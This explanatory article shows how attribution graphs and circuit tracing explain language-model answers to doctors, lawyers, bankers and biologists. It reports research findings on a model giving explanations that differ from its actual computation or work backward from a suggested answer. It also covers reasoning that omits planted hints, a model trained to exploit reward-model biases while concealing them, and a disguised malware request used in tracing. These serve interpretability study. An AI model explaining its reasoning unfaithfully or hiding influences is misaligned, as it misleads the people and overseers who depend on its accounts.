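# Explaining a language model's answers to lawyers, bankers and biologists by tracing its internal computation

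## What a trace of a model's computation is, and what experts want from it

A language model produces text one piece at a time, through arithmetic on billions of numbers set automatically during training. A trace is a record of part of that arithmetic for a single prompt. A person can use it to try to follow how facts in the prompt led to intermediate concepts and then to the answer. Such a record would be useful to lawyers, bankers, doctors and biologists, who have to decide whether to act on an answer and may have to defend it later.

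In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, a doctor's description of a patient: a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances. It then wrote that the findings suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and that disturbed vision is a warning that it may be getting worse. A doctor would find that reason sensible, but we can't tell from it whether that is why the model gave the answer.

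### Tokens, layers and features

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's, so the blood pressure reading can affect what the model computes at the end of the prompt. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

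A neuron usually responds to several things that look unrelated, and the common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers have recently begun to dispute how serious this problem is. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that much of the confusion comes from poor tools and poor guesses. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his example of an image-model neuron that fires at both fox faces and car fronts, which he now interprets as a detector of pointy objects. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does will ever guarantee understanding all of it, and it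 is too early to tell whether the approach works on the largest models.

Most tracing work avoids the problem by examining features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word, a symptom or a diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues trained a component with 30 million features to imitate the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. People label a feature by reading passages that activate it, so the label is a human judgement and sometimes a rough one. In the pregnancy case, Lindsey and colleagues found active features for preeclampsia, although the word isn't in the prompt.

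### Four records that share a name

Researchers and vendors use "trace" for at least four kinds of record, and a buyer can easily mistake one for another. In an invented example where a bank's system recommends cutting a customer's credit limit, each kind would contain different information.

| Record | Question it can answer | What it might hold here |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | What justification does the model offer? | A paragraph about two late payments |
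| Log of tool calls | What did the system do, and what came back? | It fetched the payment history and never opened the income file |
| Input-word scores | Which parts of the prompt moved the output, and by how much? | High scores for "late" and "92% utilised" |
| Record of internal features | Which intermediate concepts did the model compute, and how did they combine? | Late payments activate a "job loss" feature, which pushes the limit down |

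A model's stated reasoning is useful because a lawyer can look up the case it cites and a banker can redo the sum. But it is self-reported and can differ from what actually caused the model's behaviour, as *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Logs record the steps taken by agents, systems in which a model searches, queries databases and takes actions over many steps. The finance benchmark *FinTrace* (2026) uses "trace" to mean this kind of log. It consists of 800 expert-annotated sequences of tool calls across 34 categories of financial task. The 13 models evaluated struggled to use the information they had retrieved and to produce good final answers, even where they chose their tools well, so a log of well-chosen tool calls can still end in a poor answer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), presents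 a method for turning a log into a report for non-technical readers. The method splits the user's goal into small requirements and records whether the agent behaved as if it had settled each one, and what evidence in the log supports that. The report would show, for example, that an agent proceeded as though it had verified a customer's income when no tool output supported this. Vineis and colleagues say that the method does not assess whether the final answer is correct.

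Input-word scores come from older methods, such as SHAP and LIME, that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Chaduvula and colleagues found that these methods gave stable rankings on a simple classification task (a rank correlation of 0.86), but could not reliably identify which constraint an agent had violated in a particular failed run. A second limit matters more for explaining a single answer. The scores cover only the prompt, not the model's steps from the prompt to the answer. A high score for "30 weeks gestation" is equally compatible with a model that used preeclampsia as an intermediate step and one that went directly from pregnancy to a stock question about eyesight.

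Only a record of internal features describes what happened between the input and the answer, and such records take several forms. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) pairs a financial agent's log with readings from two probes, which use the model's internal activity to estimate whether a step needs a tool and how risky the call would be. On a follow-up turn that needed no fresh data, the estimated need for a tool fell to 0.202, though the conversation was still about finance. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into the concepts present there. These methods estimate a quantity or list concepts. An attribution graph, which *Circuit Tracing* computes on a more readable copy of the model, also links the concepts to each other and to the answer, so it comes closest to an account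 of the computation.

### Why not just ask the model?

Asking a model to explain its answer takes almost no effort. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that reading an attribution graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If models' own explanations were reliable, there would be little reason to trace their computation.

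A model can be wrong about how it reached an answer, and the clearest evidence comes from an addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it gave 95. Asked how, it described the method schools teach, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph shows a different method, with two parallel paths. On one, features for rough size combine "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. On the other, features that track only final digits combine a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95. The researchers computed the graph again for the conversation where they had asked for the explanation, and found the same features.

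The model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from how it did the arithmetic without any deceit. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted whatever internal machinery gave the right token. The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also mislead, even though the model reads its own words as it goes on. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23423, which it cannot readily compute, and then multiplying by 5. They told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph indicates that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed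 the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" in the original model, the output moved away from 0.8. Someone reading only the text would think that the model had calculated the cosine and confirmed the suggested answer. A lawyer who mentions the conclusion she hopes for could likewise get reasoning that was worked backward from it.

To measure how often a model's text omits something that influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint in a question, keep the cases in which the hint swayed the answer, and check whether the text acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 such cases from open-weight reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text before the visible answer. In 55.4% of them, the thinking text acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged it. Someone who read only the answer would have missed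 the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases. The rate of acknowledgement varies widely with the kind of hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports acknowledgement in 1–3% of cases when the prompt leaked the answer, in 17–47% when the hint appealed to the model's tendency to please the user, and in over 80% when the hint was a correct equation.

These percentages are less certain than they look. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall faithfulness of 69.7% with one automatic grader and 82.6% with another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole design, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against counting keywords, since a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases the reasoning, and that this bias builds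 up over many sentences, mostly without being mentioned. Each sentence might then contribute to the answer, but the text would still leave out the hint's influence.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should tell its reader. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to influence the answer only through the written reasoning. An expert whose prompt included a client's preferred outcome more simply needs to know whether that preference swayed the answer. If it did and the explanation omits that influence, the omission harms her whichever definition of faithfulness is used.

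Asking a model how it reached an answer is probably less informative with newer models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning to be harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same post announces that Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the main groups behind attribution graphs, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards nearer-term safety uses. The team has thus turned to less complete ways of getting evidence from inside models while the need for that evidence is growing.

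### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to the reader. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* that a correct answer does not show that the reasoning printed above it is faithful.

"I carried the 1" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and an explanation can also be faithful but sound implausible. When Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the year in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active, as it was for 36 + 59. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the correct year. A chemist told only about the feature might conclude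 that the tool was broken. But when the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which showed that the model was using the addition feature to predict the year.

The doctor's case shows both properties. The graph ran from the patient's signs to preeclampsia and then to its other symptoms, much as the written rationale described. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its preferred question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. This experiment showed that the rationale was right about its main point. The wording alone could not have shown this, because it was no more convincing than the wording about carrying the 1.

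### Four purposes, and what each demands

The doctor wants to check one answer, so she needs a trace that shows which facts contributed to it, through which concept, and roughly how strongly. In the preeclampsia graph, the pregnancy features contributed most, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, the headache and the liver results contributed much less. She can disagree with that weighting. But the trace doesn't establish that the answer is right, because a model can reason consistently from a medical error it learned in training. She also can't count on getting a readable graph. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe this patient as a textbook case.

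A customer who contests a decision needs to know what would have changed it. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a credit-limit recommendation. An explanation may name the influential factors without showing how the system combined them, so the paper calls for a trace that connects particular payments to the system's inferences about the customer and shows how the proposed limit changes when one removes the late-payment updates. If the limit stays the same, the late payments were not needed for the decision, even if the bank's letter emphasizes them. The customer may also ask why the system ignored her new job. Attribution graphs are weak here because they describe active features, and Lindsey and colleagues say that the method generally fails to explain why a relevant feature was inactive.

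An auditor wants to know how a system usually behaves, so one trace is rarely enough. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cater to known biases in a reward model, the auxiliary model that scores answers during training. Those researchers had also penalised it for mentioning the biases. When a user asked for top law schools, the model listed five and then added a reminder to call 9-1-1 on witnessing a crime. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text was presented without the conversation format. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the 9-1-1 reminders from 42% of sampled completions to 6%. An audit needs this kind of evidence, a recurring internal pattern with a measured effect on behaviour, but these investigators already knew which goal to look for. For agents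 that cancel reservations or move money, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) lists more everyday questions: which policy an action was based on, where its parameters came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. Auditors could probably answer most of these better from a good log than from a feature graph.

A biologist may care less about the model than about what it has learned from scientific data. If the model predicts well, it may have learned a pattern that nobody has described yet, and a trace might reveal it. Goodfire published work of this kind in January 2026, under the title *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The trace has to isolate a pattern definite enough to test on new samples or in laboratory experiments. A faithful trace is not enough, because the pattern it accurately describes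 may be a quirk of the model's training data.

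## Computing a trace for one prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described how to compute an attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing* and a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues. In their introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. Either method would produce "Austin", so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

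### Swapping the MLP layers for features

The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. The neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret, so the first step is to train a substitute for those layers.

That substitute is a transcoder. It takes the input of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output, using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder, a list of weights that determines what it responds to, and a decoder, a list of numbers that the feature adds to the output when active. A feature's activity is the sum of the residual stream's values, each multiplied by its encoder weight, or zero if that sum falls below a threshold.

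Training penalises the transcoder for deviating from the real output and for having too many features active at once. These penalties conflict because a transcoder with more active features is more accurate but harder to read. The largest transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*, with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had an average of 235 features active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token.

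These are cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and every later one. In the simpler per-layer kind, a feature contributes only to its own layer, which makes the graphs longer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-link chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. If the original model also contains that loop, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

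The replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of all its MLP layers. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it, and the errors compound. The test was harder than ordinary text, because the researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees this often can't explain the original's answers.

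### Making the copy agree on this prompt

The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for every prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record, at each layer and position, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. They add that difference to the copy's output as a constant. Each constant appears in the graph as an error node, which feeds into later nodes but has no inputs and no known interpretation.

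They also hold two sets of numbers fixed at their values from the original run. The first is the attention pattern, or how much each position drew on each earlier one. The second is the set of divisors the model uses to rescale the residual stream before it enters each layer.

The result, which *Circuit Tracing* calls the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so a tool that displays a trace next to the model's real answer should not present the match as a sign of accuracy. The copy could reach the answer by a different mechanism, and a change to the prompt or to a feature could make the two behave differently. Researchers check for this by changing features in the original model.

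### Edge weights, and why they add up

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features (each at a particular position), the error nodes, and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source *s* to a later feature or output *t* shows how much *s* directly contributes to *t*. When the source is a feature, its weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity on this prompt and w(s→t) is the effect of each unit of that activity on the target. The second factor comes from

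w(s→t) = Σ decoder(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · encoder(t)

with the sum running over every layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads. J is a matrix that describes how the fixed parts of the model carry information from the source's position and layer to the target's. For tokens and error nodes, which have no activity level, the list of numbers that they add to the residual stream takes the place of the decoder.

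As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature is active at the word "Dallas" with strength 5. An attention head at the end of the prompt takes 60% of its information from that position, and each unit that arrives raises the input to a "say Austin" feature by 0.5. The edge weight is then 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose also that a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.0 and an error node contributes −0.3. The total input to "say Austin" is 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 2.2, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. Halving the Texas feature's activity would halve its contribution to 0.75 and leave the other two unchanged.

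The sum works only because the attention pattern is fixed. An attention head first computes what share of its information to take from each earlier position. It then copies the information in those proportions, after a transformation that is the same for every prompt. The copying is linear, so doubling what is at a position doubles what arrives from it, but the shares depend nonlinearly on the contents of all the positions together. If the 60% in the example could change along with the Texas feature, the feature's effect would depend on everything else in the prompt, and no single number on an edge could describe it. The rescaling divisors and the original MLP layers would cause the same problem. With the attention pattern and divisors fixed and transcoders replacing the MLP layers, a feature's input before the threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

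This keeps the amount of computation fairly low. A single backward pass from a target gives the contributions of all the earlier nodes to it, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*. Repeating the pass for each active feature and each output token fills in the whole graph, so the computation grows with the number of active features. At 235 active features per token, a 10,000-token contract would have more than two million. For longer prompts, *Circuit Tracing* starts from the output and expands only the most influential nodes.

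### Pruning, labelling and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the matrix of total influences is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

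An influence score treats positive and negative effects alike. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, basketball features push "basketball" up and "football" down. Anyone who wants to know whether a fact counted for or against an answer has to look at the signed edges.

A person then labels the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the output tokens they promote. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and features in late layers often promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every two-digit sum, they found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from examples alone. For example, they had thought the "6 + 9" feature from the addition problem represented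 any sum ending in 5. They ask how much worse this must be with "dozens of gradations of refusal features", and the same worry applies to features for degrees of negligence or credit risk.

Language models can do the labelling faster, with mixed results. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that an older automatic method described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer method that also used the promoted tokens labelled it "cities". *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups features and describes the groups automatically. Its labels for a version of the Dallas prompt included "state capitals broad" and the baffling "Huntington state names".

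A label can also be accurate in general but misleading for a particular prompt. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a graph of the Dallas prompt contains a feature that responds to the word "capital" in financial contexts, such as loans and capital markets. The feature probably responds partly to the word itself, whatever its meaning, but a banker who saw that label in the graph of a geography question might suspect a mistake.

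Merging features into groups helps with this, because a group's name can describe what its members do on this prompt. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, a model has to supply the acronym for a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate this step by clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The groups therefore depend on a person's judgment of what matters in the graph, and two analysts could reasonably draw different diagrams from it.

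### The graph for Dallas

After grouping, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has three main routes to the answer:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"
- capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
- Dallas → say Austin → "Austin"

The Texas features and the "say a capital" features also raise the probability of "Austin" without going through "say Austin". The first two routes together make up the two-step reasoning, in which the model works out the state and that it should name a capital, then combines the two. The last route is a shortcut that skips Texas, which would be expected if the model had often seen Dallas and Austin mentioned together. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and the shortcut. Their interventions on the Texas features support the claim that it uses two-step reasoning.

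So the model both reasoned and remembered, and this is probably common in professional questions too. A model asked about a famous case may apply the legal test and also recall the outcome. A diagram that omitted the recall shortcut would make the model look more methodical than it was, and readers could easily miss this because everything left in the diagram would be true.

Hanna and colleagues found a Texas step in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller open model from Google. Their published graph combines six features into the Texas group. The step appears in two unrelated models, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one transcoder, though the prompt is about as simple as a two-step question can be.

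### How much of the answer a graph accounts for

Two scores from *Circuit Tracing* measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output through features, with no error node involved. The completeness score is more lenient. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

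A small invented graph shows the difference. The output takes 0.5 of its input from feature A, 0.3 from feature B and 0.2 from an error node. Feature A takes 0.7 of its input from tokens and 0.3 from error, and feature B takes 0.6 from tokens and 0.4 from error.

| Route to the output | Share of influence |
|---|---|
| Tokens → A → output | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Tokens → B → output | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
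| Error → output | 0.20 |
| Error → A → output | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Error → B → output | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

The replacement score is 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53. The completeness score weights the output by 1, A by 0.5 and B by 0.3. The fractions of their input that do not come from error are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the weighted average is 1.33 / 1.8, or about 0.74.

The other 0.47 of the influence starts at error nodes. The original model computed that part from the same prompt, but the graph can't show which words it came from or what concepts it passed through. The figure is not the chance that the answer is wrong or the share of it that is random. Suppose the output is a recommendation to cut a credit limit, A stands for late payments and B for heavy use of credit. The late-payments feature supplied half of the output's direct input, but 0.3 of that feature's own input is unexplained, so a reader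 can't conclude that the late payments listed in the prompt account for half of the decision. She also can't rule out that the customer's postcode played a part, because it could have acted through any of the error nodes even though it has no node of its own in the graph.

This makes a graph much better evidence that something contributed to an answer than that it didn't. Experts often want to rule something out, such as the influence of a protected characteristic on a loan decision. With a replacement score of 0.53, the characteristic could easily have affected the decision without appearing in the graph.

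On the researchers' test prompt about telephone interviews at the US patent office, the cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. The length of the chains probably explains most of the difference in replacement scores. If a fifth of the input is lost to error at every link, 0.64 of the influence survives two links and 0.41 survives four.

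Pruning lowers the scores further, because removed nodes count as errors. The researchers varied how much influence to keep in the graph for another made-up acronym:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A tool builder has to choose a row in a table like this one, and should report the score of the graph shown on the screen, not the full graph behind it. The final diagram, with perhaps a dozen named groups, is harder to score. Anthropic's researchers chose not to score theirs, because such diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, like the features that detect a maths problem. They use graph scores as a rough guide to flag prompts on which the method does badly, and a tool could use them to reject unsuitable scenarios.

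### What the method leaves out

Fixing the attention pattern makes the edges add up, but it also causes the method's biggest limitation. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to that position. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" showed little more than that the model said "B" because there was a "B" in the prompt. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because the model selected the correct option by directing attention to it. Investigating further, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct options and that had an effect in interventions, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They report many cases in which this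 limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

Professional questions often require the model to find the right passage and repeat what it says. For example, a lawyer might ask which clause of a contract governs late delivery. If the model picks clause 14, the graph would show the text of that clause contributing to the answer, but not why the model chose it over clause 9, which is what the lawyer would want to check.

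The standard graph also omits features that stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people and facts suppress them. The model may invent an answer because these features were wrongly suppressed, but the graph would not show this. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it is involved. They found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictitious "Michael Batkin".

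The method can fail completely on unusual text. The researchers traced a model's refusal of a request for malware that was disguised with odd capitals and scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The transcoder's training data presumably included little text of that kind. A badly scanned contract or a string of laboratory codes might cause similar trouble, so it makes sense to check the scores on real documents as well as clean examples.

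Finally, each graph explains only one token. A legal memo of 600 tokens would need 600 graphs, and each would treat the text before its token as part of the prompt. If the memo states early on that a limitation of liability is valid, the graph for its conclusion may lead back to that sentence and stop. Explaining that sentence takes more graphs. Most of a long answer's reasoning may lie in such sentences, and the method has no way to combine their graphs.

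### Open tools and the models they cover

Anthropic released open-source tools for computing these graphs in May 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The software library, circuit-tracer, computes a graph from a prompt, prunes it, displays it and lets the user intervene on features. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two tokens, which is useful for studying decisions. For example, a graph for "approve" minus "deny" shows what favoured one over the other and leaves out whatever raised both equally.

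Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, offers the same functions and requires no programming. Users can type a prompt, get a graph within seconds, group its features and share the result as a link. They can also upload graphs computed elsewhere, so a team could trace its own model and view the graphs on the site.

Both tools need access to a model's internal activity and transcoders trained for that model, which limits them to a few open models. The table shows the coverage that Hanna and colleagues described in November 2025 and that Lin, Chanin and Hanna described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* in April 2026.

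| Model | Transcoders for circuit-tracer | Graphs on demand on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B (Google) | Per-layer and cross-layer | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | Per-layer and cross-layer | No |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B (Alibaba) | Per-layer | 4B; also 1.7B, with attention |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are all far smaller than the ones professionals usually consult. If a product paired an answer from a leading commercial model with a trace from Gemma-2 2B, the trace would explain a different model's computation, even if both models gave the same answer.

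Prompt length is another constraint. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it capped prompts at 64 tokens, though Lin expected to raise the limit soon (*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, 2025). The description of the pregnant patient would barely fit in 64 tokens. Running circuit-tracer locally avoids the cap, but the table of edges grows quickly with prompt length. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for the larger models.

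A team that needs another open model can train its own transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, takes roughly 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. A bank could easily afford this one-off cost. Paying people to label the features for each scenario may well cost more.

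### Later work on attention and long answers

Several groups have since worked on the blind spots. The research group OpenMOSS extended the replacement method to the attention layers, so that readable units replace these as well as the MLP layers. Lin and colleagues describe how Neuronpedia displays the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Triangles represent attention units, and circles represent transcoder features. Clicking a triangle shows the features that contributed most to directing attention from one position to another, including pairs with one feature at each position. In the contract example, such a pair might link a feature for "late delivery" in the question to one for "delay" in clause 14. This would help answer the lawyer's question, but this kind of tracing has so far been available only for a very small model.

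*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method for long answers. The nodes in its graphs are pieces of text from the prompt and the answer, whereas the graphs described so far also include internal features. For each generated token or sentence, CAGE uses an existing input-scoring method to estimate how much each earlier piece of text influenced it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then adds up the influence along all paths through the graph, using the same matrix calculation as the pruning step in circuit tracing.

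In an invented memo, 0.8 of the influence on the conclusion might come from an earlier sentence and 0.2 from the user's question. If 0.9 of the influence on that earlier sentence came from clause 12 of the contract, clause 12 would get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the credit for the conclusion. Older methods count only the prompt's direct influence and would give clause 12 nothing. Walker and Ewetz found that CAGE made such scores more faithful on multi-step reasoning tasks with small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, by up to 40% on average and up to 134% in a single comparison.

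CAGE could show an expert which documents a long answer depended on, and through which of the answer's sentences. Walker and Ewetz state that it does not directly interpret the model's internal computation, so it would not reveal a step such as "Texas" that the model never wrote down. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any evidence that counted against the conclusion. A judge or a doctor would usually want to see that evidence.

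*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* keeps internal features but makes them coarser. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features that describe a whole turn of a conversation, so a graph can link one turn to another without a separate set of nodes for every token. Sparse autoencoders are related to transcoders, but they reconstruct a model's activity at one point instead of imitating a layer. In tests on 300 conversations of two, four and six turns, both the completeness and the replacement scores rose with length. The reason is unclear, but one suggested explanation is that the prompt's tokens make up a smaller share of the total influence in long conversations, in which case the higher scores would not mean better explanations.

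Anthropic's own recent work takes a different approach. In July 2026, its researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens identifies the concepts a model's internal activity is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the activity's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts. The representations of these concepts form what the researchers call the J-space, which they compare to the brain activity that a person can report and reason with. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers.

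The lens is attractive for someone building a scenario because it lists concepts that the model could put into words, so nobody has to interpret thousands of unlabelled features. On the Dallas prompt, the list would ideally include "Texas" before the model writes "Austin". But it would not show whether the model derived Texas from Dallas, or whether it also used a shortcut. The researchers also say that most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space, so a concept's absence from the list would be weak evidence that the model did not use it.

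## Choosing the scenario and its comparison prompts

A scenario is a prepared prompt that an expert can explore together with its trace. Whoever builds one has to choose a model, a question, an output token to trace back from, and comparison prompts, which are versions of the original prompt with one fact changed. A poor choice can produce a graph that is unreadable or that explains something the expert didn't ask about.

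### The model

Outsiders can trace only open models, so the model traced in the scenario will usually be much smaller than the commercial one the expert uses. This gap may shrink. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* lets users explore features in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the site is adding support for tracing with the transcoders from the same release.

A trace of a small model shows one way to get from the question to the answer, and a larger model may use another. Some steps recur across models, as the Texas step did in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2 2B. But size also changes how models work. When Lindsey and colleagues ran the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese through two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features across languages more often than the smaller model did. A small model may also lack the relevant legal or medical knowledge, in which case there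 is no correct reasoning to trace.

The builder can't compare the two models' internal activity, but she can compare their answers. She should give both models the scenario's prompt and every comparison prompt. If the commercial model changes its answer when a fact changes and the small model doesn't, the small model's trace can't be used to explain the commercial model's answers. Matching answers on all the prompts are only weak evidence that the two models work alike. In either case, the tool should name the traced model next to the trace.

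The format of the prompt can also change the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked about the same fictitious person in a conversation, its output was an apology that it could find no record of him. A builder who traces a bare sentence because it is tidier may be explaining an answer that users of a chat product would never get. The circuit-tracer library now guards against one version of this mistake by rejecting prompts for chat-tuned Gemma 3 models unless they start with the markers that open a user's turn, according to release notes from Decode Research, the group that runs it.

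### The question

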